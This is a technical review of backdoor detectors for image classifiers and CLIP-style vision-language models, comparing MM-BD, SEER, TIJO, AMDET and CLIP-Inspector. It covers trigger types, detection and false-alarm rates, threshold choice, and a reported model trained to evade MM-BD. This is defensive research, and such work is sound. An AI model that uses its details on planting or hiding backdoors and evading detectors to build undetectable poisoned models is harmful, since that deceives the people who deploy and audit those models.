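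The second figure in MM-BD's column is higher than the first for every trigger, as expected from the gap in the linear argument. Wang and colleagues say MM-BD is effective for any number of source classes. These results fit that claim fairly well, but a backdoor with a single source class is somewhat harder to find.

MM-BD wrongly flagged 4 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. If its false positive rate were really 5%, it would flag four or more of 30 clean models about 6% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the rate is higher. Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the average detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. A defender who scans many models, most of them clean, might well prefer the lower threshold.

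On datasets with more classes, MM-BD raised no false alarms among 30 clean CIFAR-100 models and 10 clean TinyImageNet models. On GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, it flagged 10% of the clean models. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because some signs appear in far more training images than others. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the "truck" class more training images than the other classes. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it became severe. A large margin can therefore arise without a backdoor, and some clean models also contain trigger-like weaknesses.

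An attacker who controls the whole training process can train a model to evade MM-BD. Wang and colleagues trained one that kept an attack success rate of 96% and had a p-value of 0.34 under MM-BD. Its accuracy on clean images was 88.75%, about three percentage points below that of their clean classifiers.

### Attack strength and detection

MM-BD should detect strong backdoors more easily than weak ones, because the model has not learnt a weak backdoor well. Wang and colleagues tested this with clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned training image keeps its correct label. They trained four groups of ten models, with more poisoned images in each successive group. The attack success rates were 11%, 65%, 88% and 94%, and MM-BD detected the backdoor in 1, 6, 8 and 10 of the ten models, respectively.

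The number of poisoned images and the success rate rose together in this series, so it is unclear which of them makes a backdoor detectable. If it is the success rate, MM-BD may mostly miss backdoors that hardly work, which would be reassuring. But if overfitting is the cause, the number of times the model was trained on the trigger should matter even when the success rate is already high.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) provides a way to separate the two. Miller and Kesidis also co-wrote *MM-BD*, so this is a retest by people who know the method well. The researchers poisoned as few training images as they could while keeping a high attack success rate, and ran MM-BD five times on each of ten models per attack. They then repeated four of the attacks with 10% of the training images poisoned.

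| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | ASR with few poisoned images | Found with few | Found with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp (WaNet) | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| Pattern that differs per image | 92% | 76% | 88% |
| Clean-label pattern | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Slight reduction in colours (Bpp) | 99.6% | 0% | 66% |

The models in the last row classified almost every triggered image as the target class, yet MM-BD detected none of these models. A high success rate is therefore clearly not enough for detection, though it may still be necessary. Detection rates rose with more poisoning for all four triggers, which supports the overfitting explanation.

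Limiting a backdoor to a single source class also reduced detection far more than in the original tests. With few poisoned images, MM-BD found 90% of the WaNet backdoors that worked on all classes but none of those limited to one class, even though the one-class attack succeeded 91% of the time. For the chessboard trigger, detection fell from 100% to 32%.

Yang and colleagues found another cause of errors, which is that some classes have such distinctive features that they reach a very large margin without any trigger. In a clean model, such a class can set off a false alarm. In a backdoored model, its margin can rival the target's, so the target no longer looks like an outlier. They use ten clean images per class to identify each class's natural features, and penalise the search for relying on them. The search can still use the trigger to reach a large margin for the target, but the other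 classes lose most of theirs. On CIFAR-10, this raised detection of the clean-label backdoors from 30% to 76% and of the colour-reduction backdoors from 0% to 36%. The share of clean models passed rose from 86% to 96%. But the defender then needs labelled images of every class, whereas one of MM-BD's main attractions is that it needs none.

### Tests by other groups

Results from outside the original team are much worse. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran MM-BD on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean classifiers, covering four datasets and many kinds of attack. It flagged 35.1% of the backdoored models and 19.4% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 32% of the backdoored models and 26% of the clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a backdoor.

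Sparse poisoning does not explain this, because Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images by default. The network's architecture seems to matter more. In a separate test with patches on CIFAR-10, MM-BD found 87.5% of backdoored EfficientNet models and flagged 15% of the clean ones. It found only 6% of backdoored GoogLeNet models and flagged 50% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. In another test, it flagged 19 of 20 clean ResNet-50 models.

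*ArcGen* (2025) reports a similar spread. For classifiers trained on ImageNet pictures with BadNets patches, MM-BD's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.94 across eight architectures, where 0.5 is chance. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls MM-BD the strongest recent competitor to its own method for naming the target class, but reports that MM-BD's accuracy dropped to between 0% and 50% on traffic signs. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a team that won a contest on detecting backdoored models. The team started from MM-BD, which was about 60% accurate, and had to change both the search and the statistical rule.

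Most of these figures come from researchers promoting rival detectors, who had little reason to make MM-BD perform well. However, Yu and colleagues used the official code and retuned the threshold for each dataset and architecture, which should have helped it. Training also differed between the teams. Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers with the Adam optimiser, while Yu and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate. This could have affected how much the models overfit, but neither team tested it. The original paper's high detection rates are probably accurate for the models it tested, but a poor guide to models trained differently.

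### What carries over to CLIP

For each label the user supplies, CLIP computes a class logit by multiplying the cosine similarity between the image and label embeddings by a scale s. This scale is 1/τ in CLIP's training formula, where τ is the temperature, not the margin τ above. A defender can use these logits to run MM-BD on CLIP just as on an ordinary classifier.

Part of the overfitting argument also applies to CLIP. A poisoned CLIP model has been trained on many images that contain the same trigger and have captions about the same target, which pulls the embeddings of those images towards the target's captions and away from other captions. But a backdoor has more ways to produce a large margin in an ordinary classifier. Yu and colleagues point out that it can lengthen the target's weight vector in the final layer or raise the target's bias, a constant that the layer adds to the logit.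 Zero-shot CLIP has no bias for each class, and cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the backdoor can only change the directions of embeddings.

This puts a ceiling on the margin. Wang and colleagues had no reason to consider such a limit, and the following derivation is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Let u be the image's embedding and t_c the caption embedding of class c, all scaled to length 1. For any rival class k,

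$$\text{margin of } c \;\le\; s\,u\cdot(t_c - t_k) \;\le\; s\,\lVert t_c - t_k\rVert$$

The first step holds because the best rival scores at least as high as k, and the second because u has length 1. The limit is tightest for the rival whose caption is nearest to that of c, so

$$r_c \;\le\; s\,\min_{k\neq c}\lVert t_c - t_k\rVert \;=\; s\,\min_{k\neq c}\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(t_c,t_k)}$$

If the nearest caption has a similarity of 0.9 and s is 100, the ceiling is 100 × √0.2, or about 45. The ceiling does not depend on the image encoder, so a backdoor in that encoder does not change it.

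The statistic therefore depends partly on the labels the defender chooses. Suppose the target is "truck" and the nearest other label has a similarity of 0.8, which gives a ceiling of about 63. If the defender adds "lorry" to the list, with an invented similarity of 0.98 to "truck", the ceiling falls to 20. The margin of "truck" may then no longer stand out, even though the model and its backdoor haven't changed. A label that is far from all the others has a high ceiling and could look suspicious in a clean model. This resembles the problem with naturally distinctive classes that Yang and colleagues describe, except that the defender can create it by writing an uneven list.

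The search may stop well below the ceiling, in which case the ceiling doesn't constrain the result. The distance between captions still matters, because the lead over any rival equals s times that distance times the cosine of the angle between u and t_c − t_k, so a shorter distance shrinks the lead at any given angle. Dividing each r_c by its ceiling before looking for an outlier might correct for this, making the comparison fairer for labels with close neighbours. The correction would need testing on models with known backdoors, since the share of the ceiling reached with the trigger might vary between labels.

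The list also has to contain the target, or something close to it, just as Neural Cleanse needed a classifier whose classes included the target. A longer list is more likely to cover the target, but the target's margin must then be a much more extreme outlier to be detected, as the calculation with 1,000 classes showed, and the scan takes longer. Yu and colleagues needed at least an hour and a half to run MM-BD with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet on a ViT-B/16, a transformer design that CLIP also uses. If the time grows in proportion to the number of classes, 1,000 labels would take more than seven hours. DECREE avoids all three difficulties because it needs no labels. A defender who uses MM-BD on CLIP can at least repeat the scan with a differently worded list and see whether the same class stands out.

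Liang and colleagues seem to have published the only test of MM-BD itself on an image-text model, using captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The most similar method is Jindal and colleagues' CLIP-Inspector, which also maximises the margin between one class and the highest-scoring other class. Its search starts from real photographs and can change each pixel only slightly, so it looks for a faint trigger that works on many images, while MM-BD accepts any single image with a large margin. Jindal and colleagues compared CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, but not with MM-BD.

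## SEER: searching for the trigger and the target word together

MM-BD needs a list of labels that includes the target or something close to it, and captioning and image search provide no such list. SEER, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, needs no list because it treats the target as a vector. The search adjusts this vector in small steps, as it does the trigger's pixels, and then looks up the matching word.

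A defender could instead identify the target first and then look for the trigger. InverTune, a method for repairing backdoored CLIP models, optimises a small patch that changes the model's answers and takes the most common answer as the target. *GARD* (2026) reports that this worked with the original BadCLIP trigger, where InverTune correctly picked "banana", which made up 76% of the answers. With a trigger that had a different spatial structure, InverTune picked the wrong class, although the backdoor still worked 94% of the time. A comparison with a version of InverTune that was given the correct class showed that this mistake was the main reason the repair failed. In a joint search, an early wrong guess about the target does less damage, because the guess can still change as the search refines the trigger.

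Searching for the trigger and the target together is difficult in large language models because both are made of words, which a search cannot change by small amounts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that joint searches in such models oscillate so badly that they recover neither one reliably. Joint search is easier in CLIP, since pixels and embeddings both vary continuously.

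### The search

CLIP's text encoder reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Common words have a token each, and CLIP splits rarer words into several tokens. SEER puts every token through the text encoder and averages the resulting embeddings to get the starting point F₀ for the target vector F. Zhu and colleagues found that random starting points often left the search stuck in a poor local solution.

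The trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ, which work as in Neural Cleanse. Both start at 0.5 for every pixel, which amounts to a half-transparent grey sheet over the whole image. If E is the image encoder and x′ is a clean image x with the current trigger on it, the search minimises

$$L = (1 - S) + \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert F - F_0\rVert_2$$

$$S = \operatorname{average}_{x}\ \cos\big(E(x'),\,F\big)$$

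S is the average similarity between the triggered images and the target vector, so minimising 1 − S favours a trigger that brings all images close to F. The mask term keeps the trigger small, as in Neural Cleanse and DECREE. The last term penalises distance between F and the average token embedding, which is meant to keep the search among plausible texts.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much similarity is traded for a smaller trigger or a target vector closer to its starting point. Liang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 0.005 when they ran SEER in 2026. If the mask term is a plain sum over pixels, a solid 16 × 16 patch adds 0.256 to the loss, and covering another 35 pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the similarity S by more than 0.035, for example from 0.95 to above 0.985.

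Each update changes the mask, the pattern and F together. The pattern changes to move the triggered images towards F, and F moves towards them. In a backdoored model, a pattern that only partly resembles the attacker's trigger may still shift every image a little towards the target. F then moves the same way, and the next update strengthens the part of the pattern that caused the shift. In a clean model, small patterns don't shift all images in the same direction, so the search progresses more slowly.

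After each iteration, SEER ranks all the tokens by their cosine similarity to F. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a ResNet-50 CLIP model whose backdoor had "airplane" as the target. The token "airplanes" began at rank 34,662, behind about 70% of the vocabulary, and was first after one iteration. This rise was fast, though an iteration includes many updates, one for each batch of images. Other words related to aircraft also appeared in the top 20. In the clean version of the same model, the top 20 words were less related to one another, and their order kept changing.

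### From similarity to a verdict

SEER judges the model by the similarity that the search reached:

$$AI = -\log(1 - S)$$

Zhu and colleagues call this the anomaly index, a name Neural Cleanse also uses for a different quantity. Unlike Neural Cleanse's index, SEER's does not compare classes with one another, and its threshold of 3 does not represent three standard deviations.

The logarithm must be natural, because only then do the published scores match the paper's range for S, 0.8 to 1. An index of 3 therefore means an average similarity of 0.95. In the main test, the clean ViT-B/16 models had an average index of 2.63, or a similarity of about 0.928, and the backdoored ones averaged 4.2, or about 0.985. These cosine similarities are close, but the index separates them more clearly because it depends on their distance from 1, which is nearly five times larger for the clean models (0.072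 against 0.015).

CLIP normally produces similarities far below 0.9 between an image and a text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) generally found values between about 0 and 0.4 for real images and captions. A similarity of 0.928 in a clean model is therefore very unlikely to mean that the embeddings of the triggered images have reached the embedding of a word. More plausibly, F has moved away from the text embeddings and into the region of the image embeddings.

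*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind BadCLIP++) showed that CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. With λ₂ at 0.005, moving F that far would add about 0.004 to the loss, while raising S from 0.4 to 0.9 would reduce it by 0.5. The term meant to keep F near the texts therefore has hardly any effect at that setting.

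SEER can still identify the target despite this. As in zero-shot classification, the right word only has to be closer than the other words, even if it is still far away.

### How close SEER is to DECREE

DECREE and SEER both search for a small pattern that moves the embeddings of many images to one point. SEER's loss is also lower when that point is near the text embeddings, whereas DECREE's loss doesn't depend on where the point is. If this difference matters as little as the calculation above suggests, the two searches are nearly the same, and we can use the definitions to relate their numbers.

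Scale every triggered image's embedding to length 1 and let ū be the average of these embeddings. DECREE's similarity s, the average cosine over all pairs of images, is then the squared length of ū. For a given trigger, SEER's S is highest when F points in the same direction as ū, and its value there is the length of ū. Therefore

$$s = \lVert\bar{u}\rVert^2, \qquad S \le \lVert\bar{u}\rVert = \sqrt{s}$$

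with equality when F has found the best direction. A model that reaches SEER's threshold of 0.95 must have a pairwise similarity of at least 0.95², or about 0.90. In the other direction, the 0.99 that Feng and colleagues require corresponds to an S of up to 0.995, or an anomaly index of about 5.3. None of the scores that Zhu and colleagues report for backdoored models is that high. The highest is 4.83. DECREE thus insists on a tighter cluster than SEER found in any of them, although SEER's search might have reached a tighter one with a larger mask.

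The methods differ more in what they measure. DECREE fixes the similarity and scores the encoder by the size of the pattern needed to reach it, while SEER fixes the penalty on pattern size and scores the model by the similarity reached. SEER's index does not include the size of the recovered trigger, so a clean model could get a high score if the search settled on a large trigger. How likely this is depends on λ₁, the learning rate and how long the search runs, so index values are only comparable between models scanned with the same settings.

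SEER has a practical advantage over DECREE because it returns a word as well as a trigger. When the defender tests the recovered trigger on new photographs, she can add the recovered word to the labels rather than having to guess the target.

Zhu and colleagues describe SEER as the first detector of backdoors in vision-language models that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the downstream task. DECREE scanned CLIP's image encoders a year earlier under similar conditions, but it did not search for a target text. The SEER paper does not compare the two methods. Its experiments compare SEER with fine-tuning methods, which do not determine whether a model has a backdoor.

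### The test on 100 models

The main test covered ten clean and ten backdoored CLIP models in each of five settings. Zhu and colleagues started from OpenAI's models and fine-tuned the image encoders on captioned photographs. For the backdoored models, they put a trigger on 1% of the photographs. They ran the search with 5,000 clean photographs from the validation set of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned images.

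| Attack and target | Image encoder | Backdoors found | Words recovered | Average index, clean | Average index, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, "beagle" | ResNet-101 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| BadNets, "basketball" | ViT-B/16 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.63 | 4.2 |
| Blended, "bird" | ViT-B/32 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| Patch in a random place, "tent" | ResNet-50x16 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
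| BadEncoder, "stop" | ResNet-50 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

SEER found 46 of the 50 backdoored models, recovered the target word in 45 and flagged none of the 50 clean ones. Its detection rate was exactly 92%, although the paper reports "over 92%". The text success rate is the share of models whose target word the detector recovers. Near variants counted as successes here, such as "birds" for "bird" and "stops" for "stop".

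SEER's most surprising result is that it detected all ten Blended models, even though the faint Hello Kitty covers the entire image and the mask term favours compact triggers. The search probably found a smaller pattern with a similar effect on the embeddings, as DECREE apparently did with faint overlays.

The four misses seem to be of two kinds. The backdoored BadEncoder models had an average index of 3.25, so it is unsurprising that two of them fell below 3. The models with a randomly placed patch had the highest average, 4.34, yet SEER still missed two. If that average covers all ten models, the eight that SEER caught must have averaged at least about 4.7. This suggests that the search usually succeeds on this backdoor but occasionally fails badly, perhaps by getting stuck. The random placement is not itself an obstacle, because a trigger that works anywhere in the image also works in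 one fixed place, so a single mask can represent it.

BadEncoder may be harder for SEER to detect because it trains the encoder to match triggered images to reference images of the target class, so the word "stop" is involved only indirectly. Another possible reason is that its patch was the largest, at 50 × 50 pixels, and SEER's loss penalises large patches. The test cannot separate these explanations or rule out a third, because every setting combines one attack with one architecture and one target word. The successes are hard to explain for the same reason, since all ten Blended models are ViT-B/32 models with the target "bird".

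### Small triggers, phrases and several backdoors at once

Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the trigger in ViT-B/16 models with "basketball" as the target.

| White square, in pixels | Attack success rate | Anomaly index | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.1% | 2.62 | 0.927 |
| 4 × 4 | 96.1% | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 8 × 8 | 97.0% | 3.79 | 0.977 |
| 12 × 12 | 97.2% | 3.44 | 0.968 |
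| 16 × 16 | 97.4% | 3.41 | 0.967 |
| 24 × 24 | 99.9% | 3.51 | 0.970 |
| 32 × 32 | 98.0% | 3.53 | 0.971 |

SEER flagged every backdoored model in this series. It ranked "basketball" first except with the 24 × 24 square, where "nba" came first and "basketball" second. The smallest trigger, which covers 16 of the image's 50,176 pixels, was the easiest to detect. This makes sense because the search penalises size, and a tiny trigger can produce its full effect with almost no penalty. From 12 × 12 upwards the index stayed close to 3.5, and the attack success rate did not predict it.

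For the ViT-B/16 model that scored 4.2, the paper gives the trigger size as 16 × 16 in the main results but 4 × 4 in the series above. The accuracy and attack success rate it reports elsewhere for this model match the 4 × 4 row, so the main test probably used the 4 × 4 trigger for this architecture. That trigger gave the highest score in the series. With the 16 × 16 trigger, the distance from the threshold would have been 0.41 instead of 1.2.

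Targets can also be symbols or phrases. On ViT-B/32 models, SEER's top token was "%)" for the symbol "%" (index 3.30), and it recovered the word "enthusiastic" (4.10) exactly. For the phrases "stop sign" (4.30) and "on a table" (4.43), SEER found "stop" and "table". With phrases like these, a defender would learn what the target is about but not its exact wording, which could matter if she wants to reproduce the backdoor to remove it.

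Every single-word target in these tests, or a near variant of it, is in the vocabulary that SEER searches, which inflates the text success rate. A rare surname or a product name that CLIP breaks into several pieces has no token of its own, so SEER could at best return a fragment or a related word. The effect on detection should be smaller, because the vocabulary supplies only the starting point and the names for the ranking, while F can move anywhere and the verdict depends on S alone. The two target phrases support this, since neither has a token of its own and both backdoors scored well above 3.

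An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model. Zhu and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16 models, using coloured squares in different places as triggers, each with its own target. The index was 4.2 with one backdoor, 4.48 with two, 4.83 with four and 4.0 with eight. They suggest that more backdoors usually make detection easier because the search can converge in more directions. The scores rise up to four backdoors, but the model with eight scored below the model with one, so the evidence for a trend is weak. SEER named only one target in each case, so a defender who repairs a model after a scan should scan it again.

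Scanning a ViT-B/16 model with SEER took less than ten minutes on an Nvidia P100, a graphics card from 2016. The team estimates that trying every token with Neural Cleanse would take nearly 3,000 times as long.

### Where the threshold of 3 came from

Zhu and colleagues plotted the scores of the clean and backdoored models, saw that most backdoored models scored above 3 and the clean ones below it, and chose 3 as the threshold. They then reported how well this threshold classified the same models, which makes the error rates look better than they would on new models. In particular, choosing the threshold this way largely guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. It could not create the separation between the two groups, however, and their average scores do lie on opposite sides of 3 in every setting. The sample of clean models is also small, as it was for DECREE on CLIP. A detector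 with a true false positive rate of 5% would flag none of 50 independent clean models about 8% of the time.

Fixing the threshold before the test would have avoided this. Jindal and colleagues did so for CLIP-Inspector, using one default threshold for all ten datasets. They suggest replacing it only when the defender can calibrate on a separate set of models known to be clean or backdoored.

Another difficulty is that the average index of clean models varies by architecture, ranging from 1.65 for ViT-B/32 to 2.63 for ViT-B/16, which corresponds to similarities of about 0.81 and 0.93. SEER would classify a downloaded model that scores 2.8 as clean in either case. That score gives little reason for concern in a ViT-B/16, where it is only slightly above the clean average, but a ViT-B/32 with the same score deserves a closer look because it is more than halfway from the clean average to the backdoored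 one.

DECREE has the same weakness, and comparing the suspect model with a trusted clean model of the same architecture should work as a remedy here too. Both models need to be scanned with the same settings. In 2026, Liang and colleagues kept the threshold of 3 but used a learning rate of 0.5, whereas the original search started at 0.1. With these settings, SEER flagged 10% of their clean ResNet-50 models and between 20% and 100% of the backdoored ones, depending on the attack.

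## TIJO, AMDET and CI: detectors for triggers in text, in both inputs or across the whole image

DECREE and SEER search for a compact pattern in the image. That search can fail if the trigger is a word, if the backdoor needs a word and an image pattern together, or if the backdoor is outside the encoders and responds to a faint change in every pixel. TIJO, AMDET and CLIP-Inspector (CI) were built for these cases. All three still use trigger inversion, but each requires the defender to have something extra, such as a trusted clean model or a list of classes.

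### A trigger split between the image and the question

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a fixed list. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* that such a model can have a backdoor with a two-part trigger: a small patch in the centre of the photograph and a particular word at the start of the question. In their example, the patch and the word "consider" together change the answer to "wallet", while either alone should leave it unchanged. Users are therefore very unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. A detector that searches only images or only words can find at most half of the trigger.

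Walmer and colleagues published TrojVQA, a collection of 840 clean and backdoored VQA models for testing detectors. Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), a team with several of the same members, used it to test TIJO, a detector that searches for both parts of the trigger at once.

The VQA models in TrojVQA do not process pixels directly. A separate object detector, which the team assumes is clean, selects 36 regions of the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers. The VQA model combines these numbers with the question. Searching for a patch of pixels did not work, because the object detector might not select a region containing the patch, and too little of the patch's information survived even when the team forced it to. TIJO instead searches for a vector f that it adds to the numbers for all 36 regions, along with a word w that it puts in front of the question. If D(x) stands for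 the region descriptions of photograph x, and q is the question, the search for a candidate answer a is

$$\min_{w,\,f}\ \operatorname{average}_{(x,q)}\Big[-\log P\big(a \mid w\,q,\ D(x)+f\big)\Big]$$

The loss is close to zero when the model gives answer a to almost every question about every photograph. TIJO can adjust f in small steps, but it has to replace w with another word each time. It computes the direction in which the current word's embedding would have to move to lower the loss, then picks the vocabulary word furthest in that direction.

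TIJO runs this search for 15 steps on every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss. In a backdoored model, the attacker's answer should reach a much lower loss than any answer in a clean model. The table compares the area under the ROC curve for the joint search with that of searches for a word or an image trigger alone.

| Trigger in the backdoored models | Neural Cleanse | Word search | Image search | Joint search |
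|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | – | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| A patch of one colour | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| An optimised patch | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| A word and a patch of one colour | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| A word and an optimised patch | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All two-part triggers | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Only the joint search works well on two-part triggers, and it loses little on the others, so the defender doesn't need to know which input contains the trigger. The optimised patches are harder to detect than the plain ones. Walmer and colleagues fitted them to make the object detector register a chosen object, such as purple flowers. The object is unrelated to the attacker's answer, so these are not semantic triggers, but the result is an early sign that fitting a patch to a model's concepts can make a backdoor harder to find. The evidence is weak because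 the 0.86 varied by about 0.10 between cross-validation rounds.

To decide whether a model is backdoored, Sur and colleagues train a logistic regression on models already known to be clean or backdoored. Its only input is the lowest loss, so training it amounts to choosing a threshold. The choice matters because typical losses differ between architectures, and some clean models also reach a loss near zero. On the two-part triggers, the classifier was correct about 86% of the time. Building a collection of known models takes a lot of computation here too, since the TrojVQA study used more than 4,000 hours of GPU time.

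The recovered word exactly matched the attacker's in 76% of the models with two-part triggers, and some of the misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases". The image half is less useful because f, once converted back into a patch of pixels, almost never activated the backdoor, so the defender can't test it by stamping the patch on photographs. The recovered trigger's success rate also didn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones (0.53). TIJO doesn't limit the size of f, and a large enough change can make even a clean model give a chosen answer.

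These results do not carry over directly to CLIP, because it has no list of answers to search and each of its two encoders would receive only one part of such a trigger.

### Text triggers and assimilation

A backdoor in CLIP's text encoder can affect image generation as well as classification, since some text-to-image generators use the same kind of encoder to interpret prompts. In one example from *Assimilation Matters*, the paper that introduced AMDET, a single trigger makes the encoder always produce the embedding of "cat".

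A text encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each. AMDET relies on the finding that these vectors become unusually similar when the text contains a trigger, an effect the paper calls assimilation. The average cosine similarity between token vectors was typically around 0.8 in texts with a trigger and clearly lower in ordinary texts. DECREE uses almost the same formula, but applies it to the embeddings of different images rather than to the token vectors within one text.

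The paper attributes assimilation to attention, the weights that determine how much each token takes from the others. In a text with a trigger, most of the weight falls on the trigger, so all the tokens take up the same content. Attention is also concentrated in ordinary texts, where most of the weight falls on the marker that opens every text, but their tokens still differ. The paper's proof assumes that this marker contributes very little compared with the words, so the words keep the tokens distinct. A trigger contributes about as much as any other word for the same weight, so when most of the weight falls on it, its content dominates.

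To scan an encoder, AMDET inserts an artificial token vector v after the opening marker in each of 4,000 prompts and adjusts it in small steps. If f is the suspect encoder, f₀ a trusted clean one, P a prompt and P_v the same prompt with v inserted, the search minimises, averaged over the prompts,

$$L(v) = -A(P_v) + \lambda\cos\big(f(P_v), f(P)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(f(P_v), f_0(P_v)\big)$$

A is the average similarity between the tokens, so the first term rewards assimilation. The λ term pushes the output away from the prompt's original meaning. The γ term pushes it away from what the clean encoder produces for the same input, which favours vectors with an effect specific to the suspect encoder. (The paper gives λ and γ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone repeating the scan should check the published code.)

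AMDET flags the encoder if v passes three tests on separate prompts:

- The similarity between tokens is above 0.8 in at least 99% of the prompts.
- The output points away from the original one, with a negative cosine similarity, in at least 95% of the prompts.
- At least 80% of the curvature measurements around v are positive, meaning that the loss rises around v like the sides of a bowl.

The curvature test is there because clean encoders can also contain vectors that behave like triggers.

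The test set had 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones, based on CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss). The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long, and the target was either a text or an image. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged models that are backdoored) and F1, which combines precision with the detection rate. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders in each row.

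| Encoder and target | Backdoored flagged | Clean flagged | F1 | Match with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 91.7% | 13% | 89.4% | 0.86 |
| CLIP, image | 90.7% | 13% | 89.2% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP, text | 98.0% | 13% | 92.9% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP, image | 94.7% | 13% | 91.1% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP, text | 79.7% | 0% | 88.7% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP, image | 78.7% | 0% | 88.1% | 0.49 |

AMDET's F1 scores are all close to 90%, but its errors differ greatly between models. On CLIP and LongCLIP, it finds most backdoors and wrongly flags about one clean encoder in eight. On SigLIP, it raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of the backdoors. AMDET uses the same thresholds for all three models, and thresholds that were too strict for SigLIP would produce this result.

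The last column gives the cosine similarity between the encoder's output with v and its output with the attacker's trigger. On SigLIP it is only about 0.5, so a defender would recover the target much less accurately. The paper suggests that SigLIP's training loss, which is computed separately for each image-text pair, spreads the embeddings out more and makes the target harder to recover.

AMDET's false positive rate of 13% is a problem when backdoors are rare. If one encoder in a hundred has a backdoor, and AMDET flags 92% of the backdoored encoders and 13% of the clean ones, only about 7% of the flagged encoders are backdoored. The true false positive rate could also be higher. When the paper tested individual settings on CLIP, the default settings gave a precision of 76% and a detection rate of 97%, which would mean that AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean encoders. The paper doesn't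 explain the difference.

The paper says that AMDET needs no knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target. But it does need the trusted encoder f₀, and without the γ term it detected no backdoors. The defender may not be able to get a trusted encoder for an unusual architecture, just as they may not be able to get a clean baseline for DECREE. Suitable prompts are easier to get, since prompts written by ChatGPT also gave a detection rate above 92%. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, one scan took four to six and a half minutes on average, depending on the encoder.

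### Faint changes to the whole image

CI scans prompt-tuned CLIP models, in which a small network adjusts the captions to suit each image. In a backdoored model of this type, the trigger changes the small network's output, which shifts the captions' embeddings so that the target's caption matches the image best. The trigger hardly moves the image's own embedding, so triggered images don't form the cluster of embeddings that DECREE looks for.

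For each class c, CI searches for one perturbation δ that it can add to any photograph to make the model choose c:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \operatorname{average}_{x}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|\le \tfrac{4}{255}\ \text{at every pixel}$$

Here ℓ_k is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption of class k. The limit lets each colour value change by at most 1.6% of its range, which is too little to notice, but CI can change every pixel. DECREE and SEER instead allow large changes and penalise the area covered. The search makes a single pass through 1,000 unlabelled photographs, in 32 steps. Jindal and colleagues also tried maximising the target's score alone, as in the simpler method that Wang and colleagues rejected for MM-BD. Triggers recovered this way succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 91% for those recovered by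 maximising the margin.

CI next measures how often δ works on photographs that it did not use in the search. A backdoored class should combine a high success rate with a low loss during the search, so the score of class c is

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

where each z is the number of standard deviations above the average class. CI standardises these scores once more and flags the model if the largest is at least 2.

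The threshold of 2 looks too low for 50 classes. If a clean model's scores followed a normal curve, the largest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three, yet CI flagged only one of ten clean models in the test. This is probably because of an extra condition, given only in the paper's supplement, that makes a score invalid if the recovered trigger succeeds less than half the time. On a clean model for Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the best recovered trigger for any class succeeded only 34% of the time.

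The test covered ten datasets, each with one clean model and four backdoored ones. The triggers came from Blended, WaNet, the BadCLIP attack by Bai and colleagues, and SIBA, which changes about 3% of the pixels very slightly. CI flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models (95%) and named the right class in 37. Its false positive rate was 10%, based on only ten clean models. CI classified 94% of all 50 models correctly, though Jindal and colleagues give this figure as the share of poisoned models detected. CI's area under the ROC curve was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse and 0.69 for Pixel Backdoor, an inversion method that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

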